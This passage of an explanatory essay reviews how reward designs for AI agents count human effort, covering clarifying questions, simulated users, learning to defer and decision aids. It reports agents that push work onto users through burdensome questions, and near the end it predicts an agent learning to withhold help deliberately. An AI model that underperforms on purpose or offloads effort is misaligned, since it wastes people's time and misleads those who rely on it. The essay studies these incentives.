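Sun and colleagues trained four versions of Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model. They did the same for web research, where the agent answers difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. The low-effort score is the percentage of sessions counted as low-effort.

| Reward in training | Software: task | Software: low-effort | Web: task | Web: low-effort |
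|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.59 | 43.70 | 18.20 | 37.60 |
| Task only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 25.45 | 39.60 |
| Task and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 | 23.00 | 44.79 |
| Task and effort | 55.48 | 87.15 | 26.60 | 47.42 |
| All three (full method) | 56.26 | 75.55 | 26.63 | 47.69 |

In the software task, adding the effort term raised the low-effort score by 45 points without the preference term and by 38 with it. The task score changed little, falling by 1.3 points in the first comparison and rising by 2.9 in the second. Most of the burdensome questions therefore can't have helped the result much. Sun and colleagues explain that agents trained without the effort term tend to ask the user many poor questions and neglect the ones that would let the agents proceed.

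The harm from leaving effort out of the reward is harder to see. Training on the task alone lowered the software agent's low-effort score by only 1.25 points, and in web research the score rose by 2 points. So this reward mostly failed to make the agent easier to work with, but it didn't make it much harder. The small decline may hide a larger change, though. The task-only agent was far better than the untrained model at finding the right functions, so it should have made fewer bad guesses and earned a higher low-effort score. More demanding questions may have cancelled out that gain.

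During training with the full reward, the software agent went from asking 0.5 questions per session to 1.2, and most of the increase was in easy questions. Medium questions rose at first and then fell, and hard ones stayed negligible. Without the effort term in the reward, the agent asked more and more medium and hard questions. Sun and colleagues call this agent lazy, but unlike the silent reasoner in the mathematics pairs, it kept working and passed parts of the job to the user.

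They also ran a preliminary experiment to choose the size of the penalties.

| Effort term | Questions per session | Good questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 |
| Penalties | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The penalties removed nearly all the poor questions but also more than two thirds of the good ones. The small bonus for easy questions brought some of those back.

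Some of the growth in questions may come from the preference term, which the version without the effort term still had. One of the twelve preferences in training belongs to a user who wants at least three questions, and an agent that asks this user nothing loses 3 points, more than it can earn from the task, although another preference deducts 1 point for asking any question. The table of scores supports this explanation, because adding the preference term lowered the software agent's low-effort score both with and without the effort term. For an agent rewarded purely for success, the evidence of effort shifting is the small decline from 43.70 to 42.45.

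Sun and colleagues also tested the agent trained to locate functions on a harder task, fully repairing 100 bugs, again from vague requests. It repaired about 36% of them, compared with 29% before training, and asked 1.8 questions per session instead of 0.1, or roughly 24 extra questions for each additional repair. Most of the questions were easy, so the reward does not penalize them, but a programmer might still prefer fixing some of those bugs to answering questions about them.

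### When people answered the questions

Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the fully trained agent, the untrained model and GPT-5. Each agent attempted the same 100 bugs. Participants could see the full report and the correct fix for each bug, so they had at least as much information as the simulator.

The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents. Participants thought it asked about the right number in 79% of cases, and they often complained that the others asked too few. They rated it 3.75 overall, against 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. But it asked more hard questions than the other agents, as well as more easy ones, even though hard questions had almost disappeared in simulation.

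The trained agent resolved 71% of its bugs and the untrained model resolved 70%. The trained agent asked more hard questions for nearly the same result, which looks like effort shifting, but answering questions is only part of a user's work. Participants said the untrained model often started coding too early and went in the wrong direction, leaving them mistakes to correct. Sessions lasted about ten minutes, judging by the pay rates, but the published results don't compare how long people spent with each agent. The study also didn't include an agent trained on the task reward alone, so it can't show whether the effort term saved anyone work.

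Sun and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the gap between simulated and real effort. The question about the error message, for example, counted as low-effort because the simulator could read the steps in the full report. A person who had reported the bug in 11 words might have had to reproduce it first and write down each step. If they no longer remembered the details, they might have had to answer the same question again, since participants complained that the trained agent sometimes repeated questions they couldn't answer.

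An agent's low-effort score can depend on which model plays the user. Sun and colleagues tested the same trained agent with five different user models, and its score ranged from 74.85 with GPT-4o to 89.45 with GPT-5.

### Charging by length, or not at all

Other training methods from 2025 measure the user's effort more crudely or leave it out. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the length of the conversation. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) have no penalty for anything the user does.

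| Method | Penalty for user effort | What the user does for free |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 0.1 per medium question, 0.5 per hard one | Answers easy questions |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.0001 to 0.0005 per token, up to 1 | Thinks, looks things up |
| Zhou and colleagues | None | Replies for up to 10 rounds |
| Qian and colleagues | None | Replies for up to 16 turns |

CollabLLM scores a whole conversation:

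$$R = S - \min(\lambda N,\, 1) + J.$$

$S$ is the task score, $N$ is the number of tokens the user reads and writes, and $J$ is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the assistant is. To judge a single reply, Wu and colleagues simulate the next two turns several times and average the scores of the resulting conversations. A question that looks unhelpful by itself can therefore score well if it leads to a better answer.

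The rate $\lambda$ is 0.0005 for coding and mathematics, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens. In mathematics, training cut the assistant's average output per conversation from 3,400 tokens to 2,370, but conversations of those two lengths incur the same penalty. In coding, the average fell from 1,590 to 1,310, which reduces the penalty by 0.14 points. The penalty treats typing a word the same as reading one, and it omits the time users spend working outside the conversation, which can be half an hour for a very short question.

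The engagement rating, by contrast, encourages the assistant to ask questions, because the judge gives high marks for asking all the relevant ones. After training on coding, the assistant asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions in a separate test, up from 16%, and on 28% of questions that were already clear, up from 10%.

Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with an assistant over at least eight turns. Those who used CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained model, and rated their documents slightly higher. People whose model had only been prompted to ask questions took longer than either group, partly because it kept asking unnecessary ones. This is good evidence that training with a simulator can save people time. It doesn't show that the length penalty was responsible, because the assistants differed in the whole reward, not just the penalty.

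In SWEET-RL's coding task, the agent has to write a Python function from an incomplete description. The simulated partner sees a reference solution and answers questions about it but doesn't write code. The agent receives 1 point if the function passes all ten hidden tests and nothing otherwise, no matter how many questions the partner had to answer. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 6.9% of the time without asking questions and 22.4% of the time when it asked them. Training raised the success rate with questions to 40.4%.

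In the web-design version, the partner compares the agent's page with the intended one and describes the differences, up to ten times. A person would probably find this tedious. The Minecraft assistant earned more for finishing early, but Zhou and colleagues do not discount later rewards.

UserRL trains agents in games and tasks such as booking travel or working out the hidden rule behind a set of numbers. The agent earns a reward for each bit of progress, and the best-performing versions use a discount, so a reward counts for more the sooner it comes. As in Minecraft, this gives the agent a reason to be quick, but a turn that earns nothing reduces its total reward only if it delays a later one.

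Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model earned its last reward at turn 2.3 on average. After training, the average was turn 5.4 without the discount and 6.1 with it. Qian and colleagues treat this as an improvement, because the untrained model gained little from its later turns and the trained models scored much higher. They also warn that long conversations become tedious. Some of these turns are searches or final answers, so we can't tell from the figures exactly how much more the user had to write.

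The trained models did better when real people replaced the simulator in two of the games. In one, which was not used in training, the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of. The 4-billion-parameter model's score in that game rose from 0.61 to 0.78. People treated the game as a joint effort and offered hints, while the simulator mostly replied "yes", "no" or "maybe", so the agent's higher score came at least partly from its partner doing more.

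A reward can also depend on how useful the user's answer is. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps to predict the correct answer. This should discourage pointless questions, but the reward is the same whether the reply took five seconds or an hour. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) penalizes the interruption and the answering time separately, an approach that belongs with the rules for handing cases to people.

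### Simulated users are easier company

Several tests from 2026 compare simulated users with real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers who needed help with a flight or an order. They gave the same 165 tasks to 31 simulators and used the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

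The simulators were polite, wrote at length and gave most of the details at once. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. An agent trained with such a user may learn to expect a complete answer to one question, when it would need to ask a person three. It also rarely sees a user lose patience. The study tested agents without training them, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to coding. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in this kind of test.

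In the customer-service study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. They rated efficiency almost the same in both groups. In that setting, a reward for passing the check would reflect very little of the customer's experience.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* trains assistants that differ only in their simulated user. One simulator was a model told to play a person, and another had learned from real users' messages. During training, the first assistant's score with its own simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared replies during writing tasks, they preferred that assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained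 with the more realistic simulator 58% of the time.

On a separate set of real requests, the choice of simulator made no significant difference for coding and debugging, perhaps because success there depends more on solving the problem than on the conversation. So the result is only a limited worry for software agents. It is also about which replies people liked, and people can like an agent's replies even when it asks them to do too much.

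Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help when users leave things out. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random sentences in a simulated user's replies from the agent. With 40% of sentences hidden, the success rate of an agent trained with complete replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2% in a shopping task. In a booking task, they told a trained agent that replies might be incomplete. It then asked about five times as often after an incomplete reply, but its success rate fell by 1.2 points. A single question at the right moment was much more effective. A reward for success alone would not have penalized the agent for asking those useless questions.

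Simulators could also learn what annoys people. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on records of real conversations to rate each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view. Most of the people in those records never gave a rating, so another model had inferred reference ratings from what they wrote. The largest simulator's ratings correlated with these at 0.45, compared with 0.42 for a model of the same size that was only told to act like a user. The reference ratings may miss work that users don't mention, such as spending twenty minutes fixing a reply before asking about something else.

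### Counting corrections as well as successes

Some newer coding benchmarks measure the user's work directly. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded sessions between people and coding agents into repeatable tests, and counts how often a simulated user has to correct the agent. Agents that completed more tasks needed far fewer corrections. Better agents can therefore save their users work even if they aren't penalized for creating it, which may partly explain why the task-only agent's low-effort score barely fell. But the benchmark compares different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of their training rewards. The simulated user also can't interrupt an agent or edit a file, both of which take up a programmer's time.

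*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) ranks models by their success rate, adjusted for the burden on the user. It compares this ranking with one based on real users' sessions, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.80, compared with 0.60 for SWE-Together's ranking and 0.53 for a benchmark with no user. If there are no ties, 0.80 means that the two rankings order nine out of ten pairs of models the same way, and 0.53 means about three out of four. The benchmarks also use different tasks, so the burden adjustment may not explain the whole difference.

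The accuracy of the burden estimate depends on when the simulated user steps in. One of the errors that *SWE-WhatIf* checks for is a simulated user letting the agent continue at a point where the real user intervened. Each such error leaves work that a person actually did out of the estimate.

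## Handing cases and questions to a human

In tests of coding agents, a simulated user has to step in at the right moment, but in many other systems the software decides when to involve a person. A program that screens scans or loan applications can decide a case itself or pass it to a person, and researchers call the second option deferral.

Early methods trained programs to leave a case undecided when their confidence was low, at a fixed penalty per case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores who decides those cases instead. They imagine a model that looks for melanoma and is poor at recognizing tumours without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should decide those cases itself, even when its confidence is low. Their method, which they called learning to defer, therefore trains the model on the accuracy of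 the whole system, including the human's answer whenever the model passes a case on.

The training is ordinary supervised learning, but the score is in effect a shared reward, because a right answer counts the same whoever gives it.

### The price of a human decision

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out when a system should defer. With a price on each human decision, it should pass on case $x$ when

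$$P_{\text{human}}(x) - P_{\text{AI}}(x) > c(x).$$

The two probabilities are the human's and the AI's chances of being right, and $c(x)$ is the penalty for deferring, measured in right answers. Both papers allow for a penalty but leave it out of their main objective. Without the penalty, the system defers whenever the human is even slightly more likely than the AI to be right.

Suppose a system has 1,000 cases to decide, 800 easy and 200 hard. On the easy cases, the AI is right 97% of the time and the human 98%. On the hard cases, the AI is right 60% of the time and the human 90%.

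| Price of deferral | Cases the human decides | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 964 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 956 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 896 |

With no penalty for human decisions, the AI leaves every case to the human, although it is nearly as good as the human on four fifths of them. The human's decisions on those 800 cases add only 8 right answers, or one per 100 decisions. If each human decision instead carries a penalty of 0.02, a right answer is worth 50 of them, so those 800 aren't worth making. That penalty might be too high for tumours and far too low for misfiled emails. It doesn't have to be exact, though, since any penalty between 0.01 and 0.30 divides these cases the same way.

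If the reward includes no penalty for handing cases to the human, tiny differences in accuracy can determine who does most of the work. For example, if the AI's accuracy on the easy cases rose from 97% to 98.1%, the human would handle 200 cases instead of 1,000.

Learning to defer can also affect what else the AI learns. Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can specialise in cases that people handle poorly. In one of their examples, the classifier is too simple to handle both of two groups of cases, and the human makes no mistakes on the larger group. The best classifier then learns the smaller group and defers the larger one to the human. Their training formula also has an optional weight that reduces how much the classifier learns from examples the human got right.

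When a classifier has limited capacity, the team is most accurate if the classifier neglects the cases people do well and defers those to them. But the classifier then stays bad at those cases, so deferring them remains the right choice. The weaker footballer in the example from Sunehag and colleagues stopped shooting for much the same reason. A larger classifier could learn both groups of cases, and a penalty for each human decision would then encourage the system to use what it had learned.

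### Limits on workload

An organisation that can't set a penalty for each human decision may still know how many decisions its staff can make, and can use that number as a limit. In the example, a limit of 200 cases has the same effect as a penalty of 0.02. With a limit of 300, the human would take the 200 hard cases and 100 of the easy ones, and the team would get 957 right. The extra 100 decisions would add one right answer, so a limit can allow decisions that aren't worth making.

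Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system that works through a series of images and chooses who labels each one. It earns 1 point for a correct label from either party. If $A$ is the expected reward and $N$ is the human's share of the images, the training objective is

$$A - \lambda_u \max(0,\, N - N_{\max}) - \lambda_l \max(0,\, N_{\min} - N).$$

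The multiplier $\lambda_u$ grows as long as the human gets more than the maximum share, so it acts as a penalty whose size training finds by trial and error. The other multiplier, $\lambda_l$, grows when the human gets too little. Zhang and colleagues set the human's limits at 55% and 65% to leave the AI with about 40% of the images. The lower limit can push the system to give the human images that the AI would label better.

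Their simulated human also gets tired. Its accuracy rises a little as it warms up, then falls as it labels more images. Fatigue can change the best division of work even when the reward has no penalty for human effort. If deciding all 1,000 cases in the example lowered the human's average accuracy on the easy ones from 98% to 96%, the team would get 948 right, fewer than the 956 it gets when the human decides only the hard cases. A system that assumed a constant 98% would still send the human the easy cases.

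Zhang and colleagues compared their method with four older ones that assume the human never tires. The scores below show the team's accuracy on a collection of everyday images, averaged over every division of the work from all human to all AI. Each method was trained on the same fatigue pattern it was tested on.

| Simulated human | Best older method | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.8 | 79.6 |
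| Normal fatigue | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Rapid fatigue | 67.4 | 72.4 |

Sharing work between a human and an AI helps more as the human tires. Mixed teams beat both the human alone and the AI alone when the human was tired, but they did no better than leaving all the work to one party when the human stayed accurate.

The score therefore counts the human's effort only when fatigue causes mistakes. A radiologist who stays accurate through an exhausting afternoon does not lower it. The simulation also treats every image as equally tiring. Zhang and colleagues did test their method on a fatigue pattern from real mammogram readers, who found 78% of what they were looking for at first and 66% after 100 readings. The method still performed best, although no radiologist worked with it.

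A fixed limit can't distinguish a quiet morning from a busy afternoon. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) applies its limits over the long run and gives each decision-maker a separate one, to reflect staffing and availability. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, let the price rise with the number of cases already waiting. Suppose each waiting case costs $h$ per round and the experts clear one case per round with probability $\mu$. If no more cases arrive, clearing a queue of $b$ cases costs on average

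$$D(b) = \frac{h\,b(b+1)}{2\mu}.$$

Adding a case to that queue therefore carries a waiting penalty of $h(b+1)/\mu$. If $h$ is 0.01 and $\mu$ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.02 when nobody is waiting and 0.20 when nine cases are. The human's advantage on the hard cases in the example is 0.30, so passing one on is worthwhile only while fewer than fourteen are waiting. If more cases were on their way, the penalty would be higher, because they would have to wait too.

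Saketos and colleagues also found a reason to defer that doesn't depend on the case, which is to learn how accurate the language model is. Their system can tell whether the model's answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If a few lucky early reviews make the model look reliable, the system stops deferring and never gets the evidence to correct its estimate. Their algorithm therefore assumes low accuracy until reviews show otherwise, which gives the experts extra work at the start. The system uses these reviews to learn when it can skip the experts, so a study that measured only the first week would overstate their long-run workload.

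### Robots that ask for help

An agent hands over less work when it asks a question than when it defers a whole case. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. When the arm asks for help, an expert program chooses its next move. Under their method, SPARQ, the arm asks only if its progress has stalled or reversed, and then has to wait before asking again.

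| When the arm asks | Success | Share of question budget used | Questions per success | Return after paying for questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 | 91.1 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| When stuck (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 | 192.4 |

SPARQ did as well as constant asking with half the questions, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika explain that help is about equally useful at any moment because the task is so simple. The experiment therefore shows that the arm needed fewer questions, but not that SPARQ chose better moments to ask them.

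The penalty of 0.05 per question didn't cause the reduction in questions either. The arm that always asked had the highest return even after these penalties, so an agent free to choose its own rule would have had no reason to ask less.

We can also infer little from these success rates about what the arm could do alone. An arm that always asks makes no moves of its own, so its 100% is the oracle's success rate. That arm needed 1.33 moves per success, and if the SPARQ arm needed about as many, the oracle was still making half of the SPARQ arm's moves. Testing the arm with the oracle switched off after training would show whether it had learned from its questions how to manage by itself.

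Questions can also be about what a person wants. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, had a simulated household robot help simulated people over several days. Before acting, the robot could ask what the person was trying to do or which task needed doing. He and colleagues score it with

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}.$$

The version of the robot that asked the most questions was highly accurate but not the most efficient. Another version, which learned when to ask through reinforcement learning, was also accurate and asked fewer questions.

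This score penalizes questions heavily. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.60. If it asked one question at every step and was then always right, its score would fall to 0.50. Another question raises the score only if it adds more than $U$ correct actions on average, so the better the robot already is, the harder asking is to justify. He and colleagues acknowledge that their formula penalizes every question equally, whether the answer is one word or a long explanation.

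### Agents that guess instead of asking

Many language models ask humans too few questions, even though a team score that ignores the human's time should encourage them to ask too many. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 software and database tasks for *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. In one database task, for example, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". The agent usually discovers such gaps only after it has started work.

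The agent can question a simulated human, a language model that supplies the missing detail if the question is specific enough and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database, full details | Database, must ask | Software, full details | Software, must ask |
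|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

The models could do most of these tasks when they had the details, so the drop comes mainly from failing to get them. Newer models do better. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks when it had to ask, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.4.

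GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task, although nearly four details were missing on average. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per software task, which should have been enough, but only 26% were relevant, and its questions uncovered only 35% of the missing details. An agent can therefore take up a person's time with the wrong questions and still guess the remaining details in the same session.

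Trinh and colleagues then trained a model to ask. For an attempt with $u$ useful questions and $v$ useless or repeated ones, the reward was

$$R = 0.3u - 0.1v + \frac{\text{missing details found}}{\text{missing details}}.$$

The formula doesn't include task success. Training on success alone would probably have worked poorly, because an agent has to uncover every missing detail to solve the task. If it had a 30% chance of finding each of four details, it would find all four in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. The other attempts would fail, however good the agent's questions were. This is a version of the lazy-agent problem in which the agent never learns to ask for help.

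The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on 120 tasks from one field and tested on 30 others. After training, a larger share of its questions were relevant, it found more of the missing details, and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The two fields share little specialist knowledge, so the model seems to have learned something general about noticing missing details.

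The reward is generous to questions. With four details missing, a useful question earns 0.3 points plus a quarter of a point for the detail it finds, while a useless one costs only 0.1. An agent that asked five useless questions for every useful one would still come out ahead. The trained model didn't do this, since its questions became more relevant, but a longer training run might find the loophole. The benchmark's own score, Ask-F1, is stricter:

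$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2pr}{p + r},$$

where $p$ is the share of questions that were relevant and $r$ is the share of missing details found. An agent that asked five useless questions for each useful one would score only 29% even if it found every detail.

Neither measure considers how hard a question is to answer, unlike the reward from Sun and colleagues that grades questions by effort.

### When the person is busy

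In the October 2026 model from *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, an agent spends each period either searching existing records for a missing detail or doing other parts of its task. It can also send the human a question, which stays open while the agent keeps working. The human is free only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. The model applies a penalty for every period the task is unfinished, every search, every question sent and every answer.

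Take a purchasing agent that needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time. There is a 50% chance that old orders contain it, and if they do, one search will find it. A search costs 0.1. A period of delay, a notification and an answer cost 1 each, and the manager is free in half of all periods. The average total costs are:

| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else to do | 3.10 | 3.30 |
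| One step of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search the records first, because a successful search finishes the task without bothering the manager. An agent that still has to calculate supplier costs should ask the manager straight away. If the manager is free, the answer arrives while the agent does its calculations, and both are finished in one period. Searching first would delay the calculations. If the manager is busy, the agent searches the records anyway and withdraws its question if it finds the answer.

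Having other work to do therefore makes the agent ask more of the manager. The chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, and the average cost of notifications and answers rises from 1.00 to 1.75. In return, the task finishes three quarters of a period sooner and the agent searches less, so the total cost falls by 0.05. An objective that counts everyone's costs correctly thus produces a large increase in human effort for a small overall gain. The exchange is fair if the manager is waiting for the purchase, but if somebody else is waiting, the manager does extra work for that person's benefit.

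When several agents share one manager, each question can also delay the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* measures this for each pair of tasks as

$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j.$$

$V_{ij}$ is the lowest cost the pair can achieve with one shared manager, and $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the costs if each task had its own manager. Suppose neither of two agents can continue without an answer, and each period of delay costs 4 for one task and 1 for the other. If the manager is free half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the manager adds 2 to the total cost.

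In simulations with 48 tasks, agents that took into account the delays their questions caused for other agents had 12.1% lower costs and needed about five fewer answers from the manager than agents that didn't. The comparison agents already counted the manager's time in full, but they still asked too often because each one ignored the queue it was creating for the others.

A small test with language models supports this. Each run had four purchasing tasks and a scripted manager. When the manager was free a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the coordinated agents asked 3.0 questions per run instead of 4.0. Costs fell by 11.2% on average, though they varied widely over the ten runs. When the manager was always free, coordination made little or no difference.

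The agents in the model never guess, although guessing caused most of the problems in the benchmark from Trinh and colleagues. Every answer the agents receive is also correct.

### Who pays for each mistake

When an agent can guess instead of asking the user, the choice depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how long a wrong guess would take to repair. Suppose answering a question takes the user two minutes and repairing a wrong guess takes an hour. The agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 1 in 30 chance of being wrong. Even an agent that is 90% sure should ask, so a user who complains about its questions may be better off with them. If the repair takes only four minutes, the agent should guess unless it is more than 50% likely to be wrong.

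In this example, the user spends time either answering the agent's question or repairing its wrong guess, and a reward for success alone may count neither. If success is checked before anyone repairs the work, training favours asking about everything, because only a wrong guess lowers the reward. If it is checked after the user has repaired the work, the agent gets full reward whether or not it asks, so training gives it no incentive to ask, even when a question would save the user 58 minutes.

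Users notice more easily when an agent asks too many questions than when it asks too few. An interruption annoys them immediately, but a wrong guess may surface weeks later, after other people have built on it. A developer who adjusts an agent in response to complaints could therefore make it ask too few questions.

Deferring too many cases to a human and deferring too few often harm different people. Deferring too many takes up the reviewers' time and keeps everyone in the queue waiting. Deferring too few leaves the machine's errors with patients or loan applicants, who rarely have a say in how large the penalty for deferring is. In the example with 1,000 cases, raising that penalty from 0 to 0.02 means that reviewers decide 800 fewer cases and eight more people get a wrong decision.

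## Recruiters and decision aids: when more human work makes the better team

A deferral rule determines which cases a person decides, while a decision aid gives advice on every case and lets the person choose how carefully to check it. People tend to check less when the advice is usually right, so a more accurate aid can reduce their work without improving the decisions. A designer who wants the best decisions may therefore want the person to work harder, and may even choose a less accurate aid for that reason.

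For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform to test this. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right.

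Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter one of three AI aids or none. The aids were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and each recruiter's instructions included the figure for their aid. Recruiters judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then the 32 in the main analysis. They received their usual rate for one hour, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. In the table, the figure for each aid is the average for recruiters without an aid plus that aid's estimated effect.

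| AI aid | Seconds per application | Right decisions | Accuracy score, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% accurate | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% aid spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% aid, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They spent about as long as recruiters with no aid. Dell'Acqua describes the recruiters with the 85% aid as "asleep at the wheel", but it is just as accurate to say that the weaker aid made people spend about 50% longer on each application.

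There is much less evidence that the extra work improved decisions. The gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The 10-point score also reflects how confident recruiters were, and the weaker aid's advantage on it is borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

Recruiters followed the aid that was 85% accurate about 74% of the time and the one that was 75% accurate about 53% of the time. The 53% figure is also hard to reconcile with the recruiters' own accuracy of 75% when they used the weaker aid. To reach that accuracy, they would have had to reject nearly all of the aid's bad advice, which is surprising for people who were right only 72% of the time without help.

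Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration: is it better when the human is asleep at the wheel?*, makes the more basic objection that the 85% aid would have beaten both groups with imperfect aids if it had made the decisions itself. Recruiters overruled it often enough to bring the result down to 74%. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better aid more warmly, so the wording may have caused the difference in behaviour. He thinks the difference in time is more likely to replicate than the difference in accuracy.

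Even if the gain in accuracy is real, it takes a lot of extra time. Over 100 applications, a recruiter using the weaker aid spends 19 more minutes and makes one more correct decision.

### Choosing a less reliable AI on purpose

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had already explained why an organisation might want a worse AI. In the paper's model, an organisation needs to find a good option among many. The AI finds one with probability $E$, and an employee finds one with probability $e$, which depends on how hard they work. If the AI has the final say, the organisation uses the AI's choice when there is one and the employee's otherwise.

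The employee may prefer different options from the organisation. To isolate the role of effort, suppose the two agree completely and success is worth 100 to each of them, like a shared reward. Effort costs only the employee, whose payoff is

$$100\,[E + (1-E)\,e] - 50e^2.$$

The employee's search matters only when the AI fails, which happens with probability $1-E$. Extra effort therefore adds value at a rate of $100(1-E)$ and costs the employee at a rate of $100e$. The employee stops where the two rates are equal, at $e = 1-E$, so each improvement in the AI reduces effort by the same amount. The value of success becomes $100\,[E + (1-E)^2]$.

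| AI's chance of success | Employee's effort | Value of success | Cost of effort | Success minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 81.3 | 28.1 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 75.0 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 81.3 | 3.1 | 78.1 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 91.0 | 0.5 | 90.5 |

If the best available AI succeeds half the time, an organisation that counts only success does better with an AI that succeeds a quarter of the time, because the employee then works 50% harder. The value of success rises from 75 to 81.3. The organisation would do better still with no AI. The example exaggerates this, because an employee working without AI never fails, but a weaker AI can also be the better choice under less extreme assumptions.

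The last column, which counts the employee's effort, reverses the ranking. Every improvement in the AI now makes the result better, because the employee was already balancing success against effort. A better AI lets them work less, and they do so only as far as it is worthwhile. In this example, a less reliable AI is better only if the objective leaves out the employee's effort.

Athey and colleagues also consider who should have the final say. Suppose the AI succeeds half the time, but its choices are worth only 80% as much to the employee as the employee's own. The employee's effort is 0.5 if the AI has the final say, but rises to 0.6 if the employee has it, because an employee who finds an option can then choose it over the AI's.

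The organisation can raise effort further by biasing the AI towards options the employee dislikes. If the AI's choices were worth only 40% as much to the employee, effort would rise to 0.8. Athey and colleagues call this an antagonistic AI. It helps the organisation only when employees respond strongly to the AI and otherwise want much the same as the organisation. When effort hardly responds, or the two sides want very different things, a better AI is always preferable.

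The same incentive could arise in training. If an agent can vary how much it helps and is rewarded only for the team's success, it would earn more reward in this example by helping 25% of the time than 50%. It could learn to withhold help even if no designer chose that behavior. None of the studies in this section trained such an agent, so this remains a prediction.

### How much people slacken beside a machine

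Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested for it in Berlin by having 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others received boards on which the defects had already been marked, apparently by an industrial robot but actually by the researchers.

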